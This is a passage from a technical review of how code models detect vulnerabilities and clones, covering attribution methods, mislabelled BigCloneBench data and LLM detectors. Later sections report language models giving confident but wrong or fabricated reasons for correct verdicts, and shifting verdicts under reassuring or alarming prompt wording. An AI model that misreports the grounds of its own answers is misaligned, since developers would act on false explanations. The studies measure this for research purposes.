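Comparing vulnerable and safe functions of nearly the same length gives an estimate of how much a detector has learned beyond length. On all of PrimeVul's test functions, CodeBERT scores a vulnerable function above a safe one 83.6% of the time, and ranking by length alone does so 81.3% of the time. When Bian and colleagues matched the functions by length, CodeBERT fell to 67.0% and ranking by length fell to 50.2%. A simple classifier that uses only the frequencies of identifiers and symbols, not their order, reached 64.7%. CodeBERT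 has therefore learned something besides length, but most of it could be which identifiers and symbols tend to appear in vulnerable functions.

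## What do clone detectors rely on when they call two programs equivalent?

A clone label describes a relation between two code fragments, so researchers have no vulnerable lines to compare importance scores with. They instead ask whether the detector's prediction depends on the code that makes both fragments do the same job. The answer varies widely between detectors, and detectors can score well on the most popular dataset by recognising something simpler than equivalence.

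### Scoring a fragment against its partner

A file-reading loop may make a detector more likely to answer "clone" when the other fragment also reads a file, and less likely when the other fragment sorts an array. Two toy detectors illustrate why this complicates attribution. The difference detector answers "clone" if both fragments have such a loop or neither does, while the co-occurrence detector answers "clone" only if both have one.

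| Loop present in | Difference detector | Co-occurrence detector |
|---|---|---|
| Both fragments | clone | clone |
| One fragment only | non-clone | non-clone |
| Neither fragment | clone | non-clone |

Suppose both fragments in a pair contain the loop. Deleting it from one fragment reverses both detectors' answers, so occlusion gives the loop the same score for each detector. The detectors' answers differ only when the loop is deleted from both fragments. ASTNN resembles the difference detector because it subtracts one fragment's vector from the other's. CodeBERT reads both fragments together and could learn either rule.

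Subtraction also restricts the choice of baseline for Integrated Gradients. If both programs are replaced with blanks, their difference is zero, exactly as it is for two identical programs, which any good detector should call clones. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, therefore kept one program, a, as it was and replaced only the other, b, with vectors of zeros. The scores of b's tokens then add up to

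F(a, b) − F(a, 0)

where F is the predicted probability of a clone. These scores explain b's contribution given a. Scoring a takes a second calculation with b fixed, and the two totals can differ.

### Eight models and one pair of programs

Han and colleagues compared two models that read tokens (a transformer and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network) with six that use the syntax tree. For clone detection, they wanted the clone probability of a program paired with a blank to be close to zero. The table gives the average and standard deviation of that probability, and each model's F1 score on BigCloneBench and on OJClone, a set of student solutions to 15 programming problems.

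| Model | Clone probability with a blank (SD) | F1, BigCloneBench | F1, OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.247 (0.377) | 0.872 | 0.857 |
| Transformer | 0.020 (0.059) | 0.940 | 0.410 |
| TBCNN | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.920 | 0.496 |
| AutoenCODE | 0.107 (0.020) | 0.256 | 0.274 |
| code2vec | 0.168 (0.199) | 0.870 | 0.668 |
| code2seq | 0.014 (0.105) | 0.896 | 0.249 |
| GGNN | 0.000 (0.017) | 0.906 | 0.880 |
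| ASTNN | 0.027 (0.132) | 0.939 | 0.935 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the blank is generally neutral, which holds for most of the models but not for the LSTM. The LSTM's clone probability averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.38, which is possible only if it is near 1 for some programs. The LSTM therefore classified those programs as clones of a blank. For such a program, the token scores add up to almost zero even when the model confidently predicts "clone".

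Han and colleagues' worked example is a pair labelled Type 4. The fixed program copies the lines of several files into an output file. The other, `streamContains`, copies an input stream into memory, turns it into a string and asserts that the string contains a given text. Seven models classified the pair as a clone. AutoenCODE did not, and the line that creates the output stream received no credit in its prediction. They conclude that the tokens for input and output streams were the most important to capture, because at least one of them received credit in each of the other seven models.

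This would be easy to achieve by chance. The researchers highlighted the top 60% of tokens, so if only five tokens concerned streams, random highlighting would include at least one of them 99% of the time. Their averages over many programs are more informative. For clone detection, every model except AutoenCODE gave high scores to expressions and to the group made up of function definitions, declarations and assignments.

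Control statements mattered more when the same kinds of model classified C programs by which of 104 programming problems they solved. For one program that reverses the digits of a number, three of the four models that classified it correctly gave high scores to the `for` loop header, while three of the four that failed gave the header scores near zero. On average across solutions to that problem, the two most accurate models, ASTNN and GGNN, gave high scores to both control statements and expressions.

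This contrast is further evidence that construct rankings depend on the task, but the two experiments also differ in language and kind of code. Student solutions to small exercises use few library calls, so most of the information about what they do is in the loops and conditions. In a Java method that copies a file, type names such as `InputStream` indicate much of what the method does.

### Comparing CodeBERT's statements with people's

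Abid, Cai and Jiang (2023), in *Interpreting CodeBERT for semantic code clone detection*, compared the statements that most influence CodeBERT's predictions with those that people consider important. They took Java and Python pairs from SemanticCloneBench, checked the clone labels of a sample by hand, and labelled statements by whether they contributed to the core functionality. They then used SHAP to score each statement's influence on CodeBERT's predictions. The SHAP scores correlated only weakly with the human labels.

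The slides *Why P not Q?* (Abid, 2024) put the agreement at 53.2% for Java and 58.33% for Python. These figures look like rates of agreement rather than correlation coefficients. If so, they need to be compared with chance. If people marked 60% of statements as core and the detector independently relied on 60%, the two would agree on 52% of statements (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The Java result may therefore be no better than chance.

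In the Java pairs, method headers had the highest average impact on CodeBERT's "true" predictions, and `for` statements had the highest on its "false" predictions. These labels apparently mean "clone" and "non-clone". In Python, return statements had the highest impact on both. Headers may have mattered in Java because the two answers in a clone pair often reuse the method name from the Stack Overflow question, as in the factorial pair, whose first lines are identical. A programmer would also take a shared name as a sign of shared purpose, but would read the body before relying on it.

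The weak agreement between SHAP's scores and people's judgments could arise even if CodeBERT used the right statements, because the scores are estimates and deciding which statements are core is partly a matter of opinion. A stronger test is to delete the code that people consider decisive and see whether the prediction changes.

### Deleting what the programs have in common

Abid, Cai and Jiang (2025) ran that test on 280 Java pairs in *Measuring model alignment for code clone detection using causal interpretation*. Two people labelled each pair as clones or non-clones, and a third broke ties. Two sets of annotations marked segments of code as core differences (−2), non-core differences (−1), non-core similarities (+1) or core similarities (+2). The researchers averaged the values where marked segments overlapped.

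The experiment used the Neyman–Rubin causal model, which defines the effect of a treatment as the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. A researcher can observe both outcomes by running a detector on both versions of a pair, whereas a doctor can observe only one for a given patient. The treatment was to delete either the core segments alone or the core and non-core segments together. A parser-based tool removed whole statements or parts of them so that the remaining code was still grammatical.

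The researchers then compared each prediction with an expected outcome. If a detector correctly labels a pair as clones because of the similarities that people marked, deleting those similarities should change its answer to "non-clone". If the answer stayed the same, they concluded that something else had influenced the original prediction. For non-clone pairs, they deleted the differences instead.

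The figures below come from Abid's 2024 slides, *Unveiling the Code Model Enigma*. CodeGraph4CCDetector is built to detect semantic clones, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI. The last column gives the share of correct clone predictions that changed when the similarities were deleted.

| Detector | F1 previously reported | F1 observed by Abid | Clone predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
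| CodeBERT | 94.0% | 71.11% | 4.44% |
| CodeT5 | 97.2% | 65.9% | 49.13% |
| CodeGraph4CCDetector | 96.6% | 53.76% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | not given | not given | 89.03% |

GPT-3.5 was the least accurate of the four, so ranking them by accuracy appears to give the opposite order from ranking them by reversals. Abid and colleagues rank the detectors by alignment with human intuition and treat the most aligned as the most reliable. It seems odd to call a detector reliable when it gives the most wrong answers. The reversal rate is calculated only from clones that a detector labelled correctly, so it measures what those answers depended on, not how often the detector is right.

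Deleting any large piece of code might have had the same effect. Core similarities can make up most of a short method, and GPT-3.5 may answer "non-clone" whenever a fragment looks broken. The slides include no control in which the researchers delete the same amount of other code. GPT-3.5 also changed some answers between two runs in which nothing had been deleted. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets of predictions was 0.75, so about one answer in seven changed if each run is treated as a set of labelled pairs. Such chance changes account for part of the 89% reversal rate but are too rare to explain all of it.

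CodeBERT's 4.44% has the opposite problem, because "non-clone" isn't always the right answer after the deletion. Deleting the loop from one factorial function and the recursive call from the other leaves two stubs with the same header. Neither stub computes a factorial, but the two may well be equivalent, so a detector that still labels them "clone" could be right about the remaining code.

Another of Abid's measures helps to narrow down what CodeBERT was doing. Confounding frequency adds up the correct clone predictions that survived the deletion and the wrong predictions that it reversed, then divides by the number of correct clone predictions, false alarms and missed clones:

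(correct clones unchanged + false alarms reversed + missed clones reversed) / (correct clones + false alarms + missed clones)

Deleting only core segments gave a result of 0.77 for CodeBERT, 0.45 for CodeT5, 0.20 for CodeGraph4CCDetector and 0.09 for GPT-3.5. CodeBERT's F1 score of 71.11% implies that correct clone predictions made up 55% of the denominator of its result. About 96% of those predictions survived, which accounts for 0.53 of the 0.77. The remaining 0.24 must come from errors, so if all these figures refer to the same pairs, the deletions reversed about half of CodeBERT's mistakes.

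Deleting similarities rarely changed CodeBERT's answer from "clone" to "non-clone", so most of the reversed mistakes were probably missed clones that it recognised once the differences were gone. The difference detector would behave the same way, because it ignores code deleted from both programs and responds when a mismatch disappears. However, a detector that answers "clone" for any heavily shortened pair would produce the same figures. Deleting the similarities from pairs that CodeBERT correctly labelled non-clones would show which explanation fits. The difference detector would keep its answer, while the other would switch to "clone".

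Confounding frequency is also hard to reconcile with the study's average causal effect. If deleting similarities reverses a false alarm, confounding frequency counts the reversal as a sign of confounding, while average causal effect counts it as alignment with human intuition.

### What BigCloneBench rewards

The high F1 scores reported earlier for these detectors come largely from BigCloneBench. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) traces the dataset's problems to how it was built. BigCloneBench's creators searched a large collection of Java code for methods that might perform one of 43 tasks, such as copying a file. Human judges then decided whether each method performed the task, even as a minor part of a longer job. The creators paired all the methods judged to perform the same task and labelled every pair a clone, without anyone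 checking the pairs.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked 406 pairs labelled as clones, drawn from the category with the least textual similarity, which contains 95% of the clone pairs. They counted a pair as clones only if both methods had the same main purpose, and estimated that 93.9% of the pairs in the category are mislabelled (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%). Counting every pair they initially disagreed about as a clone lowers the estimate to 84.4%. A looser definition of a clone would lower it further, but some labels are wrong under any definition. For example, two methods are labelled as transposing a matrix, but one computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

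The pair in Han and colleagues' example probably fails this test too. One program copies files and the other checks whether a stream contains some text. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's rules for the file-copying task exclude tests, as well as methods that use streams other than files, so AutoenCODE, the only model to predict "non-clone", may have been right. The other seven learned that, in practice, the clone label means both methods contain the same operation somewhere. Giving weight to the stream declarations is sensible under that definition, and is a shortcut only when somebody uses the detector to find equivalent programs.

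Even a detector that always answers "clone" gets an F1 score of 98.4% on the full dataset, because only 3.1% of its labelled pairs are non-clones. One that recognised only copied files would still find 54% of the clone pairs. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also describe a 2022 experiment in which Yu and others trained a linear model on identifier names alone. The model performed about as well as ASTNN and two other neural detectors, whose F1 scores fell by 16% to 27% when neutral names replaced the originals.

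The version of BigCloneBench in CodeXGLUE, on which CodeBERT reached its F1 score of 96.5, contains 1.17 million non-clone pairs, several times as many as the original. Nobody has explained where the extra pairs came from. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked one method and found it in non-clone pairs with methods from all the other tasks. If most non-clone pairs contain methods from different tasks, a detector can separate them from the clones by recognising each method's topic, without comparing how the two methods work.

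Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that these labels could undermine results in 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed. They add that their figures show that detectors could take shortcuts, but don't establish that any particular detector did.

### Clones of tasks the detector hasn't seen

If a detector has learned to recognise file copying and a few other tasks, it should do badly on pairs that perform a new task. Kitsios and colleagues tested this with CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid, which arranges tokens in a grid that preserves the code's layout. They built a more balanced version of BigCloneBench, with 100 clone and 100 non-clone pairs for each of 23 tasks. In one test, they trained each detector on 22 tasks and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 23. In two others, they trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, then did the reverse. Each cell gives F1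 and then accuracy, in per cent.

| Test | CodeBERT | ASTNN | CodeGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training (published results) | 95.0 / 95.0 | 93.8 / – | 97.8 / – |
| One task held out | 85.5 / 82.3 | 77.3 / 70.8 | 66.7 / 56.0 |
| BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | 65.7 / 49.8 | 65.2 / 48.7 | 63.8 / 51.0 |
| SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench | 63.2 / 50.9 | 42.7 / 51.0 | 49.8 / 52.1 |

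F1 fell by an average of 31 points. Kitsios and colleagues give 48 as the largest fall, although ASTNN's drop from 93.8 to 42.7 is 51 points. The accuracy figures are more alarming. Half the pairs in these tests are clones, so guessing gives 50%, and none of the detectors did noticeably better when it moved from one dataset to the other. An F1 score of 65.7% may sound respectable, but always answering "clone" would give 66.7%. That is close to what happened on SemanticCloneBench, where the reported precision and recall imply that CodeBERT and ASTNN labelled about 96% and 97% of the pairs as clones. (CodeBERT's two figures fit its accuracy only if one swaps them.)

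The published results in the first row come from other samples of BigCloneBench. CodeBERT's sample was smaller than the new 4,600-pair version, while ASTNN and CodeGrid used 40,000 pairs, 90% of them from three tasks. The change of data may therefore explain some of the drop. Mislabelled pairs could also have contributed, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul point out. Neither explains why the models were only about as accurate as guessing on SemanticCloneBench, whose creators checked its clone pairs by hand.

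The F1 scores of three generative language models fell much less, by an average of 3 points, when the one clone pair and one non-clone pair in their prompts came from a different task. Their scores on unseen tasks ranged from 59% to 68%, still below CodeBERT's average of 71.5% across the three tests.

Kitsios and colleagues also replaced the final classifier of each trained detector with one that compares the two fragments' vectors directly. This is contrastive learning, and for N pairs it minimises

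L = (1/2N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ dᵢ² + (1 − yᵢ) max(0, m − dᵢ)² ]

where dᵢ is the distance between the vectors of pair i, yᵢ is 1 for clones and 0 for non-clones, and m is a margin. Training pulls the vectors of clones together and pushes those of non-clones apart until they are at least m apart. For CodeBERT trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 84.8%. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and ASTNN's F1 score fell from 77.3% to 73.6% in the test with one task held out.

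In the original CodeBERT detector, only the last layer was trained, as a classifier on top of CodeBERT's vectors. This classifier learned a rule that didn't carry over to SemanticCloneBench, but the vectors may still have contained the information needed to recognise unfamiliar clones. Two detectors built on the same pre-trained network can therefore rely on different statements.

### Asking a language model for the reason

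A list of scores for two fragments is hard to read, and explanation tools can't always produce one. In *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) tried SHAP on GraphCodeBERT, but it didn't support the model's input structure. They asked GPT-4 to explain the detector's predictions instead. The prompt contained four or eight other pairs with GraphCodeBERT's answers and confidence scores, followed by the pair to be explained and its result. GPT-4 had to say why the detector gave that answer and quote the five lines from each program that contributed most to it.

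The programs were Java solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming competition, where two solutions to the same problem count as clones. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 200 explanations for ten pairs. A script counted an explanation as "correct" if it gave the same answer as GraphCodeBERT, "clone" or "non-clone", but GPT-4's prompt already included that answer. The score therefore measures only how often GPT-4 repeated the answer in its prompt. It was 98% with four examples and GPT-4's randomness set to zero, and 78% with eight examples. A second check found that 93% of the quoted lines existed in the programs, or 88% with eight examples.

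The researchers also read 20 explanations themselves. They judged 15 correct and 19 good, although 14 of the good ones quoted some unhelpful lines. The two readers had only fair agreement on quality, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the quoted lines were routine code that initialised a variable, started a loop or printed the "Case #" label the competition requires.

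None of these checks tests whether the quoted lines influenced GraphCodeBERT. The researchers could have deleted those lines and compared the change in clone probability with the change from deleting ten other lines. Without this test, GPT-4's explanation is a guess based on a few of GraphCodeBERT's answers and on what usually makes programs similar.

The routine lines may even have been the best part of the explanations. GraphCodeBERT misclassified six of the ten pairs that the researchers examined by hand, and in three of those cases it labelled solutions to different problems as clones. Such solutions often share little except the code that reads the input and prints the results, so this code could well have caused these errors. Racharak and colleagues suggest asking GPT-4 to avoid boilerplate. That would probably make the explanations more convincing to programmers, but it could hide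 the real reason for errors of this kind.

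## What changes when the detector is a large language model?

Using a large language model as the detector changes how one can measure a statement's influence. A detector built on CodeBERT returns a number computed by its classifier, whereas a large language model writes its verdict as text, often with reasons. Its input includes written instructions as well as code, and the code may be a whole project instead of one function. Companies with closed models don't release the weights, so nobody outside can compute gradients.

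### Scoring a verdict made of words

If the model must answer in one word, its probabilities for the next token give a score much like s₁ − s₀ in a CodeBERT detector:

F(x) = log P("vulnerable" | prompt, x) − log P("safe" | prompt, x)

If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the verdict also depends on that reasoning, which can differ from run to run. One can then run the model many times and use the share of "vulnerable" verdicts as an estimate of p. The usable methods depend on what the user has access to:

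| Access | Usable methods |
|---|---|
| Weights | All the attribution methods described earlier |
| Token probabilities | Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and FeatureSHAP, with one run per variant |
| Text only | The same four, with repeated runs per variant; also delta debugging |

Repeated runs can detect large effects, but small effects require many more runs. In the invented example for `set_name`, removing the null check lowers p from 0.90 to 0.40, and about six runs of each version are enough to make that drop twice its standard error. Removing the `strcpy` call lowers p only to 0.85, which would take about 350 runs of each version. Setting the model's temperature to zero avoids most of the repetition, but it reveals only changes large enough to reverse the verdict.

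Longer inputs add to the cost. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one detector running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read up to 225 million tokens for a single project, at a cost of $1,247.66. Occlusion would repeat that scan for every statement removed. Many project-scale detectors are also agents that choose which files to open, so deleting a statement may change what the agent reads next. The measured effect of the deletion would then include the influence of those other files.

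### Does the model look for flaws or for safeguards?

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, examined Gemma-2-2b, an open model from Google with two billion parameters. They used it without fine-tuning to classify 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C/C++ functions from PrimeVul. For each attention head, they compared the vulnerable functions that the model flagged (V) with the safe ones that it cleared (S):

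I = (m_V − m_S) + 0.5 · (H_S − H_V)

Here m is the head's average maximum attention weight, and H is the entropy of its attention, which is low when the head concentrates on a few tokens. A negative I means that the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The five highest-ranked heads all scored between −0.49 and −0.41. Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads "safety detectors" and conclude that the model mainly recognises safe patterns, such as boundary checks, and classifies code as vulnerable when they are absent.

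If so, many warnings would come from missing code, such as the length check in `set_name`. Missing code can't be given a statement score, so one would have to insert the check and record how far p falls.

The head scores could also reflect function length. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens has an entropy of log n. If vulnerable functions were twice as long as safe ones, such a head would score about −0.35 from length alone. Vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer, and the study describes no correction for this.

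The researchers then disabled parts of the model and retested it on functions it had originally classified correctly. They disabled a layer by replacing its activations with their averages over the dataset, and a single neuron or attention head by setting its output to zero.

| Part disabled | Vulnerable functions still classified correctly | Safe functions still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
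| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The last row is evidence against the safety-detector account. Head 2 in layer 0 is one of the five supposed safety detectors, so disabling it should make the model label more code as vulnerable. Instead, the model stopped detecting 38.5% of the vulnerable functions and misclassified only 4.9% of the safe ones.

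The percentages also imply that this test used about 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions that the intact model got right, it caught only 35% of the vulnerable functions and cleared 94% of the safe ones. A model that called code vulnerable whenever it found no familiar safeguard would probably make the opposite mistake, flagging safe functions as vulnerable.

Removing a whole layer is weak evidence about vulnerability in particular, because it also removes every other computation in that layer. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, disabled about 1% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen because they respond to all programming languages. The model then solved no programming problems in any of five languages. A fall from 100% to 6% could likewise come from general damage. To rule this out, one would disable layer 11 and test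 the model on an unrelated question about the same functions, such as whether they contain a loop.

The result for the 20 neurons is more suggestive, because they make up less than 0.2% of the layer and disabling them hardly affected safe functions. But the study doesn't report the effect of disabling 20 random neurons, a kind of control that Yin and colleagues used. Single neurons are also hard to interpret because models compress several features into the same neurons, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains. These 20 may therefore encode much besides vulnerability.

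### Ranking two versions is easier than judging one

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, looked for information about vulnerability inside eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They used three datasets of paired C code, each pair consisting of a vulnerable version and a secure one. For each layer, they averaged the model's internal vectors over the vulnerable versions (v̄) and over the secure versions (s̄) in the training data, and took the direction from one average to the other:

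d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

In 87–88% of test pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along direction d than its secure counterpart, compared with 50% for a random direction. Averages for groups of models were slightly lower, at 83–86%. Identifying vulnerable functions without their paired versions was much harder. When a vulnerable and a secure function came from anywhere in the dataset, a linear classifier trained on the models' vectors gave the vulnerable one a higher score at most 64.8% of the time. The same kind of classifier was far better at telling two types of weakness apart, with a median of 87.7%.

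Both results can hold because functions differ for many reasons besides vulnerability. If positions along d follow a normal distribution, the 64.8% implies that their standard deviation is about 1.9 times the average shift between the two versions of a function. The repair moves a function in a consistent direction, but not far enough to separate it from vulnerable functions that started elsewhere along d.

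A statement's contribution to a single function's overall score may therefore mostly reflect what sort of function it is. Integrated Gradients with a blank baseline has this weakness because it divides up the whole difference in score between `set_name` and the blank. Comparing `set_name` with a version that includes the length check leaves the rest of the function unchanged, so it uses the kind of difference that the models represent most consistently. Occlusion also compares two versions of one function, but it deletes a line, which security fixes rarely do, and the direction d comes from fixes.

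Melo and colleagues acknowledge that d may partly capture what edited code looks like in general, and that checking this would require pairs from refactoring or other changes unrelated to security. Their probes also measure what information the vectors contain, not whether the model uses it when it answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that more than half of 68 language models did no better than chance at telling vulnerable functions from their fixed versions, which suggests that models may not use much of this information.

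### When the wording around the code changes the verdict

So far, the parts of the input receiving scores have all been code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code fixed and changed only the text around it. They tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 435 vulnerable C/C++ functions and their 435 benign counterparts from PrimeVul, as well as vulnerable Java and Python code. The text varied in one of three ways:

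- Author: the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. A second version contrasted a long-time contributor with a first-time one.
- Framing: the prompt mentioned either the benefit of avoiding false alarms or the damage from a missed flaw. A second version asked the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them.
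- Earlier result: the prompt described the code as having been marked safe or vulnerable by an automated analysis, or as having passed or failed a check.

The researchers measured the difference in recall between the reassuring and the alarming wording as a percentage of recall with a neutral prompt. The difference averaged 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for earlier results and 18.4% for authors. On the C/C++ functions, GPT 5.2's recall was 21 percentage points higher when the prompt warned of a breach than when it praised avoiding false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall was 28 points higher when it was told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable rather than safe.

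The alarming prompts mostly changed how often the models answered "vulnerable" and did not make them better at finding flaws. Across all the C/C++ experiments, each additional point of recall came with 0.994 additional points of false alarms. In one experiment, GPT 5.2 changed its answer from "safe" to "vulnerable" for nine vulnerable functions when the prompt named the security engineer as the author. It identified the real flaw in only two of them and gave a clearly wrong flaw in five others.

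Shahriar and colleagues argue that a closer look at benign code should not produce more false alarms, and that an author's reputation doesn't remove a flaw. This is their reply to the possible objection that a careful reviewer would treat an earlier scan result as legitimate evidence.

A method that scores only statements keeps the prompt's wording fixed and assigns it no score, although the wording can change which statements seem to matter. In the delta-debugging example, the search cut the `strcpy` call from `set_name` because p stayed at 0.62 without it. If a reassuring prompt had lowered that figure to 0.45, the search would have kept the call. One solution is to score parts of the prompt alongside the code. For the five lines of `set_name` and three parts of the prompt (the author, the task and the earlier result), exact Shapley values require 256 combinations.

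### Are the model's own reasons an explanation?

A language model can generate an explanation that identifies a specific statement as dangerous, which none of the older detectors could do. People tend to find these explanations convincing. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), human raters scored Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations on whether they were correct and comprehensive, and the average was 1.94 out of 2. However, a correct and comprehensive explanation can still differ from what produced the model's verdict.

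Models often give wrong reasons even for correct verdicts. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested ten models on 114 real vulnerabilities and their fixes, and had GPT-5 compare each stated cause with one that experts had verified. The reasoning did not match in 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%). Only 52.5% of all verdicts were correct, so many of the correct ones may have been guesses.

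In one example, the flaw is a call to `strncpy` that reads out of bounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but its explanation attributed the flaw to a later `sprintf` call and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who trusted this explanation would probably change the wrong line.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues also edited 100 small test programs without changing their behaviour or the lines responsible for the flaw, for example by renaming variables and inserting dead code. The F1 score for reasoning, which counts a warning as correct only if the stated cause is right, fell by an average of 26.7 points with the basic prompt. The models' reasons therefore depended on some of the same superficial features as older detectors' verdicts.

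In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) checked explanations from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemma-4-26b and Sonnet-5 by hand. They report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their detailed figures seem to support this only for Sonnet-5. Sonnet-5 cited outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those citations were wrong. Another 34% of its answers contained claims that could not be verified from the code. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge, and 19–28% of their answers contained unverifiable claims.

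Hu and colleagues had six models record their reasoning in a fixed format, listing each pointer, memory operation and change of state, so that a program could check most of it. Errors were about equally common in records with correct and incorrect verdicts, although they should be more common with incorrect ones if the verdicts followed from the records. Errors in the changes of state, for example, appeared in 39% of the records in both groups. In 32.3% of 777 pairs, the records for the vulnerable and the patched version contained exactly the same errors. Either the verdicts have another source, or many of the errors concern details that don't affect the verdict.

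This result undermines the common assumption that good detection probably indicates reasoning that can support reliable explanations. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) relied on this assumption and began by looking for the model and prompt that detected vulnerabilities best.

A model's stated reason is best tested like any other candidate explanation. In the `strncpy` example, one could replace the `sprintf` call with a version that respects the buffer's size and see whether the verdict changes, then do the same for `strncpy`. Because a model generates text from left to right, a reason written after the verdict cannot have caused it, although both may come from the same internal computation. A reason written first can affect the verdict, and one can measure that effect by editing the reason and letting the model continue.

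### Explanations that help another model

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VulnLens, a detector that uses generated explanations as input. GPT-5.4 describes each function from seven perspectives, including data flow, memory access and object lifetime. It doesn't receive the label and is told not to call the code safe or vulnerable. A frozen model with seven billion parameters turns the code and the descriptions into vectors, and a smaller trained network combines them to predict the label.

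| Detector (526 PrimeVul functions) | F1 |
|---|---|
| VulnLens with GPT-5.4's explanations | 77.2% |
| VulnLens with explanations from a weaker model | 76.4% |
| Trained on code alone | 69.9% |
| VulnLens with explanations withheld during testing | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.4 classifying the code directly | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 given its own explanations | 53.8% |

The explanations contain useful information, and withholding them shows that the trained detector relies on them. But they can't show why GPT-5.4 reaches its own verdicts, because it wrote them without classifying the functions. When it did classify the functions, adding its explanations to the prompt lowered its F1 score, even though they help the trained detector.

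The accuracy of the explanations had surprisingly little effect on the detectors. Two reviewers rated 98–99% of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct, but only 58–66% of those from the weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The resulting detectors differed by 0.8 points. Trad and colleagues suggest that even a partly wrong explanation often mentions the relevant operations, and that the detector may learn to ignore unsupported details. The word "unchecked" next to a buffer's name can help a classifier even if the rest of the sentence is false.

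VulnLens also complicates occlusion, because a statement can influence the prediction both directly and through the descriptions. If `strcpy` is deleted from `set_name` but the old descriptions are kept, the input still describes the copy. Measuring the statement's full influence would require generating all seven descriptions again, which costs about 26 cents per variant with GPT-5.4.

### How far the leading models are from the ones studied

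Leading models now find serious flaws in widely used software. Shahriar and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.6's discovery of 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity. Melo and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that models can find such flaws autonomously. On a benchmark of 265 known vulnerabilities, Li, Jiang and colleagues found that two general-purpose coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, had higher recall than specialised detectors or traditional static analysers.

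False alarms remain common. Li, Jiang and colleagues ran the tools on 24 active open-source projects and modules, and found that 5,896 of the 6,442 warnings they examined were false. That total includes warnings from the static analysers. False-alarm rates varied widely, and the best tool's rate was 9% for C/C++ and 32% for Java.

No statement-level attribution study appears to cover these leading models on either vulnerability or clone detection. Researchers have looked inside Gemma-2-2b and open models of up to 15 billion parameters, including StarCoder 2, whose predictions barely followed changes in code metrics. In the closest experiment on a closed model, Abid tested GPT-3.5 on clone pairs after deleting their shared code. The studies of newer closed models vary the prompt or check the stated reasons, but don't measure how each statement affects the verdict.

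For a single function, occlusion would be practical even with a closed model. It would be much harder to apply to agents that search whole projects for flaws. One could save the files an agent had read, delete one statement at a time from them, and ask the model for a new verdict. This would measure each statement's effect on the verdict, but not its effect on which files the agent read.

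## How far can a statement's score be trusted as an explanation?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the graph detector ReVeal correctly flagged a function from curl, a tool for transferring data, in which `len -= cut` should have been `len -= cut + 1`. Five explanation methods highlighted different lines, none of which was the faulty one. Either the explanations were wrong about the detector, or the detector flagged the function because of something other than the flaw. It is hard to distinguish these two possibilities with the usual tests of explanations.

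### What the tests measure

Fidelity tests remove the k parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and record how far the prediction falls:

fidelity = (1/T) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ*)]

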